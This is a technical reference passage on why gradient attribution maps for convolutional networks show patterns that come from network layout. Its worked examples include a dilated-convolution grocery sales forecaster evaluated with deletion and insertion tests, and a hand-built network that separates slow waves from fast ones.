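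Luo and colleagues found that training widened the effective field of two image networks with skip connections, but left it smaller than the receptive field. The first network classified CIFAR-10 pictures, which are 32 pixels wide, and had a receptive field 74 pixels wide. Its effective field grew markedly but still did not fill the picture. The second labelled street scenes and had a receptive field 505 pixels wide. The diameter of its effective field grew from 100 pixels to almost 150, or from about 20 to 30 percent of the receptive field's width.

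Two networks are too few to show whether such growth follows the needs of the task. *Scalable data-driven modeling of microstructure evolution by learning local dependency* (2025), which uses convolutional networks to simulate how the fine structure of materials changes, describes training as fitting the effective field to the correlations in the data. *Revisiting Neural Processes via Fourier Transform and Volterra Series* (2026) notes that the analysis for random weights covers only the variance of the gradient. After training, the gradient's mean is generally no longer zero and also affects the shape of the effective field. In that study, five non-convolutional models trained on an artificial sawtooth signal learned to predict only the average of the data, and their gradient was zero everywhere, regardless of how far across the input they could reach in principle.

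The nominal receptive field is thus poor evidence of what a model uses, although designers often cite it. Tian notes that sleep-staging designers quote it in minutes of signal.

### When the bell appears in a map

A gradient map shows the bell most clearly when it is computed for a single output position, such as the next value in a forecast. If a classifier averages its outputs over the whole series, the bells of neighbouring positions overlap and add up to a constant, so the map no longer shows the bell. Suppose the ten-layer network reads 96 hours without padding and averages its 76 outputs. Without ReLUs, hours 21 to 76 all get exactly the same derivative, whatever the weights. Fewer bells overlap towards the ends, so the tenth hour has 42 percent as many routes to the output as an interior hour, and the fifth has only 1.5 percent. Zero padding makes this decline smaller, and even the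 first hour then has 29 percent. A map that fades over the first and last 20 hours may therefore reflect only the network's layout.

Networks that take the maximum over all positions fall in between. Each channel (the output of one kernel) passes the gradient back only through the window where its output is largest, so the map consists of a few bell-shaped bumps. Their positions depend on the data and on what the kernels have learned to detect, but their width still comes partly from the network's layout. A bump 10 steps wide therefore does not establish that the network detected an event lasting 10 steps.

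### Gradients that change from input to input

Balduzzi and colleagues studied how the derivative of a network's output changes with the input. Their simplest networks took a single number as input, had 200 ReLU units in each hidden layer and kept their random starting weights. They computed the derivative at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, it changed gradually, like a random walk. With 24 layers, it resembled white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the one before. They called this loss of structure shattering. The derivative of a 50-layer network with skip connections fell between the two.

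Counting routes explains this too. A route contributes to the derivative only if every ReLU along it is on. When the weights are random, contributions from different routes are uncorrelated, so the derivatives at two inputs are correlated only to the extent that the inputs share active routes. Balduzzi and colleagues assume that each input turns on half the units in a layer and that a quarter are on for both inputs. Half the units that are on for one input are therefore also on for the other, so the correlation halves with each layer and is 1/2ᴸ after L layers.

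A skip connection adds each layer's input directly to its output. Each layer then multiplies the variance of the derivative by 1 + 1 and the covariance by 1 + ½, so the correlation falls as (3/4)ᴸ. Batch normalisation slows the decline to roughly 1/√L, because each new layer contributes a smaller share of the total. Multiplying each layer's contribution by a factor β below 1 slows it further. The table applies these rates to three depths. For networks with batch normalisation, it uses the exact products in the proof, because the short formula, 1/(β√L), gives impossible correlations above 1 for β = 0.1.

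| Network with random weights | 3 layers | 10 layers | 50 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No skip connections | 0.125 | 0.001 | below 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Skip connections | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.0000006 |
| Skip connections and batch normalisation | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| The same with β = 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.82 |

These correlations are for typical pairs of inputs. Nearby inputs share more open routes, so their gradients are more alike than the correlations in the table. The evidence for nearby inputs is the experiment with the 256 inputs. The assumption about shared units holds best with batch normalisation. Balduzzi and colleagues found that without it, units in deep layers tended to be on for every input or off for every input, so inputs shared more routes. The proofs cover fully connected networks, but untrained convolutional networks with 2 to 50 layers behaved similarly on CIFAR-10 pictures. Their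 gradients approached white noise much faster with depth when they had no skip connections.

For a forecasting model that runs every hour, shattering would make the 10:00 map look unlike the 9:00 map, even though the window has moved by only one reading and the forecast has hardly changed. Shattering would not necessarily make a single map more ragged. With independent random weights and one output position, the derivatives at neighbouring time steps share no routes, so they are uncorrelated at any depth, even in a single layer.

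Mehrpanah and colleagues found that in trained image networks, depth had little effect on the fine detail in the maps, and skip connections changed it only slightly. They acknowledge that the second finding is hard to reconcile with the earlier one on skip connections. But they compared neighbouring positions within a map, while Balduzzi and colleagues compared gradients at different inputs, so the two results do not directly conflict. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of attribution methods, still describes shattering as a known property that grows with depth, although Balduzzi and colleagues expected it to decrease during training. None of these studies measured shattering in a trained one-dimensional forecaster, so the table is better read as a warning about deep networks without skip connections than as a prediction for a particular model.

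### Is the noise a method artefact?

A gradient is exact at the point where the software computes it, but it may be a poor guide even a short distance away. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) gradually moved a picture towards a copy with a little random noise added. The two looked identical to a person, and the network classified every picture along the way correctly. Yet the derivatives for one pixel fluctuated strongly, even as a fraction of the largest derivative in the picture. If a derivative changes that much over an invisible distance, we can learn little from it about what would happen if a sensor reading rose by a realistic amount, and the peaks in the map are a method artefact.

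Other noise may be real sensitivity. In *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, Kim, Koo and colleagues (2019) trained a network on CIFAR-10 after replacing one corner of every training picture with random pixels. Its accuracy hardly changed, but its gradient maps were not zero in the corner. They concluded that gradient maps can be untruthful, but the experiment doesn't show this, because pixels that are useless for the task can still affect the network's output. Training may not remove a small response to random pixels if the response rarely changes the predicted class. Replacing the corner with other random pixels and recording the output would show whether the response is real.

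Kim and colleagues also followed the gradient back through Inception V4, a deep image classifier. They found that small background values near the output grew on the way to the input, and they attribute this to repeated multiplication from layer to layer. If so, depth can make weak sensitivities as prominent in the map as the object. According to *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), it is still uncertain whether the noise reflects features the model learned or the limits of the method.

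### Averaging over noisy copies

Smilkov and colleagues define the SmoothGrad average over N noisy copies as

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/N) Σ ∇F(x + εᵢ)

Here each εᵢ is a fresh set of random numbers with mean zero and standard deviation σ. For the earlier function F(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x), whose derivative swings between −9 and 11, the exact average still swings between about −5 and 7 when σ = 0.001. When σ = 0.003, it stays between 0.89 and 1.11, close to the true effect of a change of realistic size. At σ = 0.003, however, an average over 50 copies typically misses the exact average by about 1, which is as large as the slope itself, and reducing the error to 0.1 takes 5,000 copies.

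Smilkov and colleagues recommended noise of 10 to 20 percent of the range of pixel values and saw little improvement beyond 50 noisy copies. They judged the maps by eye because they had no known correct answer to compare them with. They also acknowledged that the method might work for other reasons, such as noise affecting some textures more than others.

Their noise level suits photographs better than many series. In a window of hourly temperatures that spans 20 degrees, it adds an independent random error of 2 to 4 degrees to each hour. Neighbouring hours then typically differ by a further 3 to 6 degrees, so the average describes how the model responds to weather that never occurs. The noise can also push values outside their valid range. *AdaptGrad* (2024) estimates that these out-of-range values add noise to almost every SmoothGrad map, with a share as high as 12.6 percent.

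More smoothing also moves the map further from the original gradient. Ye and Farnia (2024), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, trained networks on separate parts of ImageNet and compared their maps for the same picture. SmoothGrad made the maps more alike across networks but less like the original gradients. They prove that as σ increases, the upper limit on the distance from the original gradient grows in proportion, while the limit on the map's sensitivity to a single training example shrinks. They suggest preferring stability when looking for general patterns in the data, and closeness to the gradient when investigating a particular wrong answer. However, some of the agreement between smoothed maps may arise because blurring leaves less detail in which they can differ. A map close to the original gradient can also be inaccurate if that gradient poorly predicts the effect of realistic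 changes to the input.

Averaging works best if noise changes the height of a peak but leaves it in place. Essafouri, Raynaud and colleagues (2026) found in *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* that the peaks moved in a regional weather model. The added noise changed the forecast by only about 1 percent, but it shifted the high-scoring areas, and averaging blurred them. In convolutional networks, they trace this to ReLUs that switch on and to max pooling, where noise can change which position has the largest value. The shifts grew when the model forecast several steps ahead by feeding its own output back in. Each repeated run adds depth, so running a three-layer network ten times in a row amounts to a 30-layer calculation.

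Their alternative, WassersteinGrad, finds a typical arrangement of the peaks instead of averaging each position separately. It first discards the signs and overall size of the scores. It did better on the weather data than the gradient methods in the comparison, but it could mislead on a series with distinct lags. If half the noisy maps peak at lag 24 and half at lag 48, its squared-distance measure places the typical peak at lag 36, where none of the maps had one.

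### Averaging along a path

Rapid fluctuations in the gradient also largely cancel in Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient along the path from the baseline to the input. For F(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x), baseline 0 and x = 1, the score is 1.008, exactly the change in the output. Software approximates the average with a limited number of points. If the scores do not add up to the change in the output, the software used too few points.

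The correct total does not guarantee a smooth or stable division among the time steps. Mehrpanah and colleagues found that Integrated Gradients maps were about as grainy as gradient maps, with an average frequency of 0.396 against 0.390 in a plain convolutional network and 0.253 against 0.263 in ResNet50. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) derives, for a single-layer model, that the stability of both methods depends on the size of the weights and on how sharply the activation function bends. Training a smoother model addresses that cause, but the map then explains a different model.

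Sundararajan and colleagues argue that the rules from which they derived Integrated Gradients exclude artefacts of the method, so any that remain come from the network or the data. But they do not require the points on the path between the baseline and the input to be realistic. For an electricity series with a baseline of zero, the path includes days when the whole grid uses a tenth of its normal power. Essafouri and colleagues raise the same objection for weather, where the intermediate states may be physically meaningless. The scores then depend partly on how the model responds to conditions absent from its training data.

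Neither SmoothGrad nor Integrated Gradients removes the bell-shaped concentration of influence in the middle of the receptive field. In a linear network, SmoothGrad leaves both the bell and the stride ripple unchanged, and Integrated Gradients only multiplies each score by the input's distance from the baseline. The network really is more sensitive to the middle of the receptive field, but a smooth bump that survives both methods may still come from the network's layout.

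## A grocery sales forecaster with dilated convolutions: uneven routes from past days to the forecast

Dilation can give some past days many more routes to the output than others, as it does in the sales forecaster from Kechyn (2026), *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?*. Kechyn also ran deletion and insertion tests on the forecaster's attribution scores, with good results on both. The case therefore shows what these two common tests can and cannot establish about an attribution map. The route counts and other worked figures below were calculated for this reference and do not come from Kechyn.

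### The forecaster and its window

The data are daily sales from the grocery chain Corporación Favorita over 1,688 days, with 174,685 series, one for each combination of store and item. A single network forecasts all of them. It takes in the last 90 days of sales, a 1 or 0 for whether the item was on promotion each day, and eight learned numbers that identify the series, and it outputs sales for the next 16 days. The design is based on *Sales forecasting using WaveNet within the framework of the Kaggle competition* (Kechyn, Yu and colleagues, 2018), which describes the second-place entry in a public contest on the same data. That entry used a separate decoder to produce the 16 days, while the new network outputs them all at once.

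The network has eight layers with kernels of width 3 and dilations that double from 1 to 128. Each layer pads with zeros on the left only, so no output depends on a later day. Skip connections add up the outputs of all eight layers. After two convolutions of width 1, the network averages the result over the 90 days, and a linear layer turns the averages into 16 forecasts.

By the usual formula, the receptive field is 1 + 2 × (1 + 2 + 4 + … + 128) = 511 days, but the window has only 90. In the layer with dilation 128, the kernel reads the current day and the days 128 and 256 earlier. The last two always fall on zero padding, so this layer doesn't combine different days. In the layer with dilation 64, the farthest weight also reaches back 128 days and always falls on padding, while the middle weight falls on real data at only 26 of the 90 positions. Three of the 24 kernel positions in the stack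 therefore never affect a forecast, and training has no information to correct their weights. Six layers, with a receptive field of 127 days, would have covered the window.

### Counting the routes

Suppose the network has one channel, equal weights and no skip connections, and that the forecast uses only the output at the last day of the window (lag 0). In each layer, a route traced back from that output can stay on the same day, move back by the dilation, or move back by twice the dilation. The number of routes to lag n is therefore the number of ways to write n as a sum of powers of two, using each power at most twice. Lag 4 has three routes (4, 2 + 2 and 2 + 1 + 1), but lag 7 has only one (4 + 2 + 1).

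Stanley and Wilf, in *Refining the Stern Diatomic Sequence*, study these numbers, which Moritz Stern described in 1858. They write the sequence as the coefficients of a product:

(1 + x + x²)(1 + x² + x⁴)(1 + x⁴ + x⁸) …

Each bracket represents one layer, and its three terms represent the three kernel positions. The table gives the path counts for this network and four variants.

| Lag (days before the last day) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
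|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel 3, output at the last day | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| The same, adding up all eight layers' outputs | 8 | 8 | 15 | 7 | 20 | 13 | 19 | 6 | 23 |
| Kernel 3, two convolutions at each dilation | 1 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 12 | 14 | 23 | 22 | 35 |
| Kernel 2, output at the last day | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Kernel 3, outputs averaged over time | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 13 | 14 | 18 |

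In the first row, lag 7 has one route, while lag 6 has three and lag 8 has four. A peak at lag 7 would be better evidence of learning than a peak at lag 8, because the layout gives lag 7 fewer routes than its neighbours. But lag 7 is not always the same weekday as the forecast. For tomorrow's forecast, the same weekday last week is lag 6, which has more routes than lag 5 or lag 7.

The number of routes has no weekly pattern over the whole window. The 13 lags that are multiples of seven average 7.5 routes, compared with 7.4 for all 90 days. The strongest pattern repeats every two days. Each even lag after 0 has exactly as many routes as its two neighbours combined, so even lags average 9.8 routes and odd lags 5.0. The count also dips every eight days, to 1, 1, 2 and 1 routes at lags 7, 15, 23 and 31, which could look like a weekly cycle on a small plot. Lag 84, which happens to be exactly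 twelve weeks back, has the most routes, with 21 compared with 8 and 13 for its neighbours.

The comb depends on the kernel width. With a kernel of 2, a route either stays at the same time step or moves back by the layer's dilation, once in each layer. The dilations are different powers of two, which add up to any given lag in only one way, so every lag has one route. The original network of this type appears to have used this kernel. *WaveNet* (van den Oord, Dieleman and colleagues, 2016) generated raw audio with dilations from 1 to 512 and gives the receptive field of one such block as 1,024 steps, which implies a kernel of 2. It then repeated the block. With three blocks in a row, the number of routes again differs between lags, but it changes smoothly, beginning 1, 3, 6, 10 and forming a broad hump.

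Later designs often use a kernel of 3. *An Empirical Evaluation of Generic Convolutional and Recurrent Networks for Sequence Modeling* (2018) illustrates its forecasting network with that kernel and dilations 1, 2 and 4. If such a network has two convolutions at each dilation, as these networks typically do, the deep trough at lag 7 almost disappears (third row of the table).

### From routes to sensitivity

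With independent random weights, the typical size of a derivative grows with the square root of the path count, so in the simplest network the forecast would be about twice as sensitive to lag 8 as to lag 7. Kechyn's network has more channels, which multiply the count of every lag by the same factor, and skip connections, which change the counts but leave the trough at lag 7, as the second row shows. Each layer also multiplies one convolution's output, squeezed between −1 and 1, by a gate, which is another convolution's output squeezed between 0 and 1. Both convolutions take the same days as input, so neither favours a particular lag, but a gate near 0 closes routes, and which gates are near 0 depends on the input.

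Averaging over time changes the path counts much more. The last day of the window can affect only the output at that day, the day before can affect two outputs, and the oldest day can affect all 90. The path count of a lag therefore becomes the sum of all the counts up to that lag in the first row. *Partial sums of Stern's diatomic series A002487* (Post, 2010) lists these running totals. There is 1 route from the last day, 14 from the day seven back and 666 from the oldest day. The comb pattern has nearly gone, and the counts now rise steeply towards older days. They still do when the eight layers' outputs are added up, with 8, 96 and 2,267 routes for the same three days.

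This layout also appears outside grocery sales. *Predicting Grain Growth in Polycrystalline Materials Using Deep Learning Time Series Models* (2025) uses three causal layers with dilations 1, 2 and 4 and averages over time.

For most products, last week's sales should predict next week's better than sales from three months ago, so a useful forecaster has to overcome the layout's tilt towards older days. It can do this in training if, for example, a layer learns to subtract the previous day's sales from each day's. When the network adds up these differences over the window, everything cancels except the last day's sales. The gradient map then has a single peak at the last day, which has the fewest routes to the forecast. But a map that rises towards the oldest days could come from the layout alone.

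### Gridding in image networks

Image researchers call a related problem gridding. *Smoothed Dilated Convolutions for Improved Dense Prediction* (Wang and Ji, 2018) explains that neighbouring outputs of a dilated layer come from separate sets of inputs. With kernel 3 and dilation 2, the output at day 10 uses days 10, 8 and 6, and the output at day 9 uses days 9, 7 and 5. If every layer's dilation is a multiple of 2, the two sets never mix. Three such layers with dilation 2 give the path counts 1, 0, 3, 0, 6, 0, 7, 0, 6, 0, 3, 0, 1, so six of the 13 days cannot affect a given output. Kechyn's stack begins with dilation 1 and connects every day in its window to the forecast, but some days have more paths than others.

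One early remedy, hybrid dilated convolution, avoids dilations with a common factor, for example using 1, 2, 3 instead of 2, 2, 2. The route counts become 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1. With dilations 1, 2 and 4 they would be 1, 1, 2, 1, 3, 2, 3, 1, 3, 2, 3, 1, 2, 1, 1. The smoother pattern comes with a slightly shorter receptive field, 13 steps instead of 15. Wang and Ji proposed mixing neighbouring values just before or just after each dilated convolution, which adds few weights.

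Yu, Koltun and Funkhouser (2017), in *Dilated Residual Networks*, found grid patterns in the class activation maps of image classifiers. They added layers with falling dilation at the end of the network, removed skip connections that carried the pattern past those layers, and replaced an early max-pooling layer that produced high-frequency signals. Their smallest classifier's error on ImageNet fell from 28.0 to 24.9 percent, but the new network had almost twice as many weights, and removing the skip connections lowered the error only from 25.2 to 24.9 percent. These studies aimed at better predictions and did not test whether gradient maps became more accurate.

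### How Kechyn scored the inputs

Kechyn wanted to divide each forecast among groups of inputs that a shop manager would recognise, such as the recent trend, the seasonal pattern and promotions. Adding up SHAP values within each group worked poorly because the sum was close to zero when a group had very few positions or when positive and negative scores cancelled. For an item that was almost always on promotion, the promotion group could get almost no credit, which Kechyn regards as a false sign that the model ignores promotions.

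Kechyn gives no figures for this failure, and a sum of zero is not always wrong. In a linear model, summing a group's SHAP values gives exactly the effect of replacing the whole group with the same baseline, so the sum is zero when the effects within the group cancel. The scores also depend on the baseline. If the example windows that stand in for missing information usually contain promotions, a promotion in the current window makes little difference by comparison.

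The replacement method starts from an input in which every value is neutral, reveals one group after another in a fixed order, and credits each group with the change in the forecast:

contribution of group k = f(groups 1 to k revealed) − f(groups 1 to k − 1 revealed)

The contributions always add up to the difference between the forecast and the neutral starting point. Each input's contribution also depends on the order of the inputs, as Kechyn acknowledges. For example, if a model multiplies two inputs with values 2 and 3 and the neutral value is 0, whichever input comes second gets the whole 6.

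### The deletion and insertion results

Kechyn adapted the deletion and insertion tests, which *RISE* (2018) introduced for image classifiers, to track the forecast instead of a class probability. The deletion test masks the highest-scoring positions first and measures how far the forecast moves from its original value. The insertion test starts from a neutral input, reveals positions in the same order, and measures how quickly the forecast returns to that value. Kechyn compared both curves with those for a random order. The gap is positive if ordering by score reaches influential positions sooner than a random order does.

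Over 30 randomly chosen series, the average gap was 0.217 for deletion (p = 0.00003) and 0.271 for insertion (p = 0.003), so these averages are unlikely to be due to chance. The result was stable across five random draws of the SHAP background, with deletion gaps between 0.216 and 0.263 and insertion gaps between 0.269 and 0.284.

The gap varies a good deal from series to series, with a standard deviation of 0.24 for deletion and 0.44 for insertion. If the gaps roughly follow a normal distribution, the scores did no better than a random order in about 18 percent of series for deletion and 27 percent for insertion. A manager looking at the map for one product therefore cannot assume the average result applies to that product.

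It is also unclear whether the tests support Kechyn's group method, although Kechyn presents them as evidence for it. The tests rank single positions, and their results changed with the SHAP background, so they seem to have evaluated the SHAP values rather than the contributions of groups.

### What a better-than-random order leaves open

The gaps are good evidence that the forecaster responds more to the high-scoring positions than to others, but they can't show whether that response comes from training or from the network's layout. The time-averaged network with equal weights, for example, has learned nothing. If its input is 90 days of identical sales and the neutral value is zero, a correct map ranks the oldest days highest. Masking the 45 highest-scoring days removes 83 percent of the output, while masking 45 random days removes 50 percent on average. The map passes the deletion test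 easily, although everything it shows comes from the layout.

The input itself can also produce a gap. Kechyn filled missing days with zero sales and did not filter the 30 series by sales volume, so some windows may consist largely of zeros. If the neutral value is close to zero, masking such a day changes almost nothing. A random order uses many steps to mask these days, while any score that multiplies by the input's distance from the baseline ranks them last. Ranking the days by sales volume, without using the model, might then beat a random order too. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), a tool for explaining models of the Earth system, includes this comparison in its deletion tests, which rank whole input fields by Integrated Gradients, by the size of the input and at random.

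Another difficulty with masking is that a forecast may change simply because the masked series looks unlike anything in training. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) measured this effect using image networks that counted pixels of certain colours. They set the weights by hand, so they knew which pixels mattered. In one version, unfamiliar colours also set off erratic responses, much as strange inputs can in a trained network. Zhang and colleagues ranked attribution methods by their insertion scores and by their agreement with the known answer. The correlation between the two rankings fell from 0.42 without the erratic responses to 0.02 with them. For deletion scores, it fell from 0.61 to 0.47.

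Insertion may be affected more because it starts from an entirely neutral input, whereas deletion starts from a real one. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion for this reason. The larger spread of Kechyn's insertion gaps fits that explanation but doesn't confirm it. Møller and colleagues ran their insertion and deletion tests with two kinds of replacement values because the choice can affect the scores.

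For time series, the most direct evidence comes from Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*. They hid a level shift, pulse, sine wave or trend at a random place in 150 steps of noise and trained two kinds of convolutional classifier to tell strong patterns from weak ones or long patterns from short ones. They evaluated the attribution maps in two ways, by how well high scores coincided with the hidden pattern and by how much more the prediction suffered when they replaced high-scoring steps than low-scoring ones. The correlation between the two measures ranged from −0.18 to 0.29. Maps for the stronger or longer pattern located it better in seven of eight datasets, but maps for the weaker or shorter pattern did better on the replacement test in six.

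These results do not prove that the replacement test failed. As Baer and colleagues point out, a classifier can recognise a level shift from its edges and ignore the middle, and a correct map would then miss most of the pattern. Zhang and colleagues trained a network that classified every training picture correctly using only the objects near the edge, although those in the centre were equally informative. A good deletion score is therefore evidence about the model's behaviour, not about where the useful information is in the data.

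### Promotions and the weekly cycle

To estimate how much the forecaster relies on promotions, Kechyn compared the average size of the scores on promotion days with the average on other days for 40 series with promotions on 15 to 85 percent of days. The median ratio was 1.02, but a few very high values raised the mean to 2.70. About 20 percent of series had a ratio above 2. Kechyn concluded that the model relies strongly on promotions for a minority of products.

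That may be right, but a high ratio can also come from the dates of the promotions. In the time-averaged network with equal weights and constant sales, promotions that fill the older half of the window give a ratio of 4.8 even if the network has no promotion input. Retraining without the promotion channel gives firmer evidence about the model as a whole. The forecast error rose only from 0.6102 to 0.6137, so past promotions add little accuracy on average.

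For the weekly result, Kechyn averaged actual and predicted sales by day of the week over 300 series, using the 16 days held out from training. The two profiles had a correlation of 0.78 (p = 0.04). Actual sales peaked at the weekend and were lowest on Thursday. Predicted sales followed a similar pattern but varied less, and were lowest in the middle of the week. The correlation is imprecise because it is calculated over only seven days of the week. Treating the days as independent gives a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.97. Adding more series would not narrow this interval much, since all of them cover the same 16 dates.

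Kechyn attributes the small swings to training for average accuracy, which favors forecasts near the mean. Averaging the convolution outputs over time could also contribute. If a steady weekly pattern shifts by one day, these outputs shift with it, and their 90-day average changes only because of padding and effects at the ends of the window. The network's inputs don't include the calendar, so those effects may be its only source of information about the weekday.

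A weekly cycle in the forecasts does not imply weekly peaks in the attribution map. The final layer has separate weights for each of the 16 forecast days, so if every training window ended on the same weekday, it could learn to add a fixed amount to the Saturday forecasts. The forecasts would then have a weekly cycle without depending on any particular past day. Kechyn does not report how the training windows were chosen, but in the 2018 version Kechyn and colleagues picked the start of the forecast at random, which rules out this shortcut there. A forecaster that learns the cycle from past sales could also lack weekly peaks if it copied only the most recent week. In that case, the map for each forecast day would have one peak in the last seven days and nothing at lags 14, 21 or 28.

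## A network built by hand to tell slow waves from fast ones: a periodic map with a known cause

In a trained forecaster such as Kechyn's, the source of a weekly pattern is partly guesswork because no one can fully describe how the network computes its forecast. Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2025), in *Time series saliency maps*, avoided this problem by setting their network's weights by hand. The network distinguishes waves of about 1 Hz (one cycle per second) from waves of about 4 Hz, and its mechanism is simple enough to describe completely. Its Integrated Gradients maps still highlight time points at regular intervals, as if those moments mattered more than others. The derivation of this periodic pattern and the other worked examples below are calculations made for this reference.

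### How the network works

The network has one convolutional layer with two kernels, followed by a ReLU and an average over the whole series. The first kernel is a low-pass filter that blocks waves above 2.5 Hz, and the second is a high-pass filter with the same cut-off. Each input is a pure wave, x(t) = a cos(ωt), where a is its amplitude and ω is 2π times its frequency.

A filter can change only the height and timing of such a wave. If it multiplies the height by a gain b, the ReLU receives a wave of height ab, keeps the positive half of each cycle and sets the rest to zero. The average of what remains is

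F = ab/π

Without the ReLU, the positive and negative halves would cancel and the average would be zero for every wave. Kechris, Dan and colleagues (2024), in *DC is all you need*, describe the ReLU as adding a constant level that depends on the strength of its input waves. Each channel therefore measures the strength of the filtered wave, and the channel with the larger output gives the class.

### Where the ripple comes from

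If a filter passes only the input's frequency, its ReLU is on for half of every cycle and off for the other half. The output is an average over N positions, so its derivative with respect to each ReLU's output is 1/N. The ReLU passes this derivative back only where it is on, which leaves a square wave with the same period as the input. This square wave is the sum of a constant ½, a cosine of height 2/π at the input's frequency, and weaker cosines at higher odd multiples of that frequency, all divided by N.

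To reach the input, the derivative has to go back through the filter. The filter removes everything except the cosine at the input's frequency and multiplies that by b. It also cancels any delay it caused on the way forward, so the gradient is in phase with the input:

∂F/∂x(t) = (2b/πN) cos(ωt)

Gradient times input is then

x(t) · ∂F/∂x(t) = (2ab/πN) cos²(ωt) = (ab/πN) (1 + cos 2ωt)

A squared cosine peaks at every crest and every trough, because a negative input times a negative gradient is positive. The map therefore has half the period of the input, so a 4 Hz wave produces an 8 Hz ripple in the map.

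Integrated Gradients gives the same map if the baseline is zero and the layers have no biases (added constants). The path from the baseline to the input then consists of smaller copies of the same wave, which switch the ReLU on and off at the same moments, so the gradient is the same all along the path. In *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021) prove that the two methods agree for every network whose output doubles when its input doubles, which includes ReLU networks without biases.

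The scores add up to F(x) − F(0), as they should. Because 1 + cos 2ωt averages 1 over whole cycles, the N scores add up to ab/π, which equals F(x), and F(0) is zero.

The real high-pass filter also passes the square wave's components at 12 Hz, 20 Hz and above. If its gain is 1 at all these frequencies, the gradient is a full square wave that alternates between 1/(2N) and −1/(2N), and the scores are a|cos ωt|/(2N). The peaks have a different shape but still occur eight times a second.

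The ReLU also doubles frequencies. *Image classification in frequency domain with 2SReLU* (2020) illustrates how it turns a 4 Hz wave into a constant plus waves at 4, 8, 16 and 24 Hz. But the final average removes all but the constant, so the ripple in the map does not mean that the output depends on an 8 Hz wave.

### Filters that pass a constant level

A low-pass filter normally also passes the constant part of the square wave, which changes the period of the map. The table shows one cycle of a repeating square wave of height 1, sampled at eight steps. One filter subtracts the mean of the cycle and the other keeps it, but both otherwise leave the wave unchanged.

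| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.92 | 0.38 | −0.38 | −0.92 | −0.92 | −0.38 | 0.38 | 0.92 |
| Score, filter removes the mean | 0.058 | 0.024 | 0.024 | 0.058 | 0.058 | 0.024 | 0.024 | 0.058 |
| Score, filter keeps the mean | 0.115 | 0.048 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.048 | 0.115 |

The input's mean is already zero, so both networks output 0.327. With finer sampling, the output would approach 1/π, or about 0.318. Each row of scores adds up to the network's output, but the first map peaks twice per cycle and the second only once.

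For the 1 Hz wave and an ideal low-pass filter with gain 1, the score is 1.14a/N at each crest and 0.14a/N at each trough. The slow wave's map therefore has one main peak per second, while the fast wave's map has eight. Someone who inferred the frequency the network detects from the spacing of the peaks would be right about the slow wave but wrong about the fast one.

A constant level in the input matters even more. If a 1 Hz wave of height 1 varies around 2 instead of 0, the low-pass channel's ReLU never switches off. The channel's output is then 2, and would stay 2 if the wave were somewhat stronger or weaker. The map still shows the wave only because the scores are computed by multiplying by the input, as with the earlier forecast that averaged 28 days.

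### What the peaks mean

The ripple in the original example reflects the network's real computation. Raising the crests and lowering the troughs makes the wave stronger, and the output rises in proportion. But the model measures the strength of a frequency over the whole series, so the peaks in the map don't mark moments with a special role. If the 4 Hz wave arrives a sixteenth of a second later, the peaks move to where the gaps were and the output stays the same.

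The ripple has twice the frequency of the input wave, so its spacing depends on the input rather than on the kernel width or a stride. In the same network, a 5 Hz wave would give a 10 Hz ripple, whereas a ripple caused by a stride would keep its spacing. The sampling rate can disguise this relation. At ten samples per second, an 8 Hz ripple is too fast to be represented, so the map of the 4 Hz wave ripples at 2 Hz instead.

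A network also does not need training to respond to frequency. *DC is all you need* separated waves of about 3, 5 and 10 Hz with a single random kernel of two weights, followed by a ReLU and an average, because the kernel happened to have a different gain at each frequency. A similar periodic pattern in a trained network's map is therefore not evidence that training created the sensitivity to frequency.

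Maps of trained networks can be hard to read for the same reason. Schröder, Zamanian and Ahmidi (2023), in *What about the Latent Space?*, trained classifiers on simulated series whose label depended on the frequency, phase or height of the main wave, or on a short distinctive shape. Their convolutional network was 96 percent accurate for frequency and phase and 99.8 percent accurate for height. But for these three properties, the maps from standard attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients, were not interpretable.

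### Scoring frequencies instead of time steps

Kechris, Dan and Atienza propose scoring the components of a series instead of its time steps. Their method, Cross-domain Integrated Gradients, needs a differentiable transform that turns the series into components and a differentiable inverse that rebuilds the series from them. The method places the inverse in front of the model, so that the model in effect takes the components as input, and applies Integrated Gradients to them.

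With the Fourier transform, the component at each frequency k is a complex number, p + iq, which records the wave's height and phase. The method treats p and q as two inputs and adds their scores:

score(k) = ∫₀¹ [ (p − p′) ∂F/∂p + (q − q′) ∂F/∂q ] dα

Here p′ and q′ are the baseline's values of p and q, and the derivatives are taken along the straight line from the baseline to the input. The scores again add up to F(x) − F(x′) whatever the path, but the path can affect how that total is divided among the frequencies.

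A pure wave has only one non-zero frequency component. At every other frequency, p − p′ and q − q′ are zero, so those frequencies score zero and the wave's own frequency receives the whole output, ab/π. Kechris and colleagues fed the network waves of many frequencies and found that the scores followed each filter's gain. They contrast this with the analysis in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, where Integrated Gradients on a one-layer network could act merely as an edge detector.

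A Fourier transform of the ordinary map would not give this result, because the map of the 4 Hz wave is proportional to 1 + cos 2ωt and its transform has peaks only at 0 and 8 Hz. Cross-domain Integrated Gradients avoids this frequency doubling by multiplying the gradient and the input one frequency at a time.

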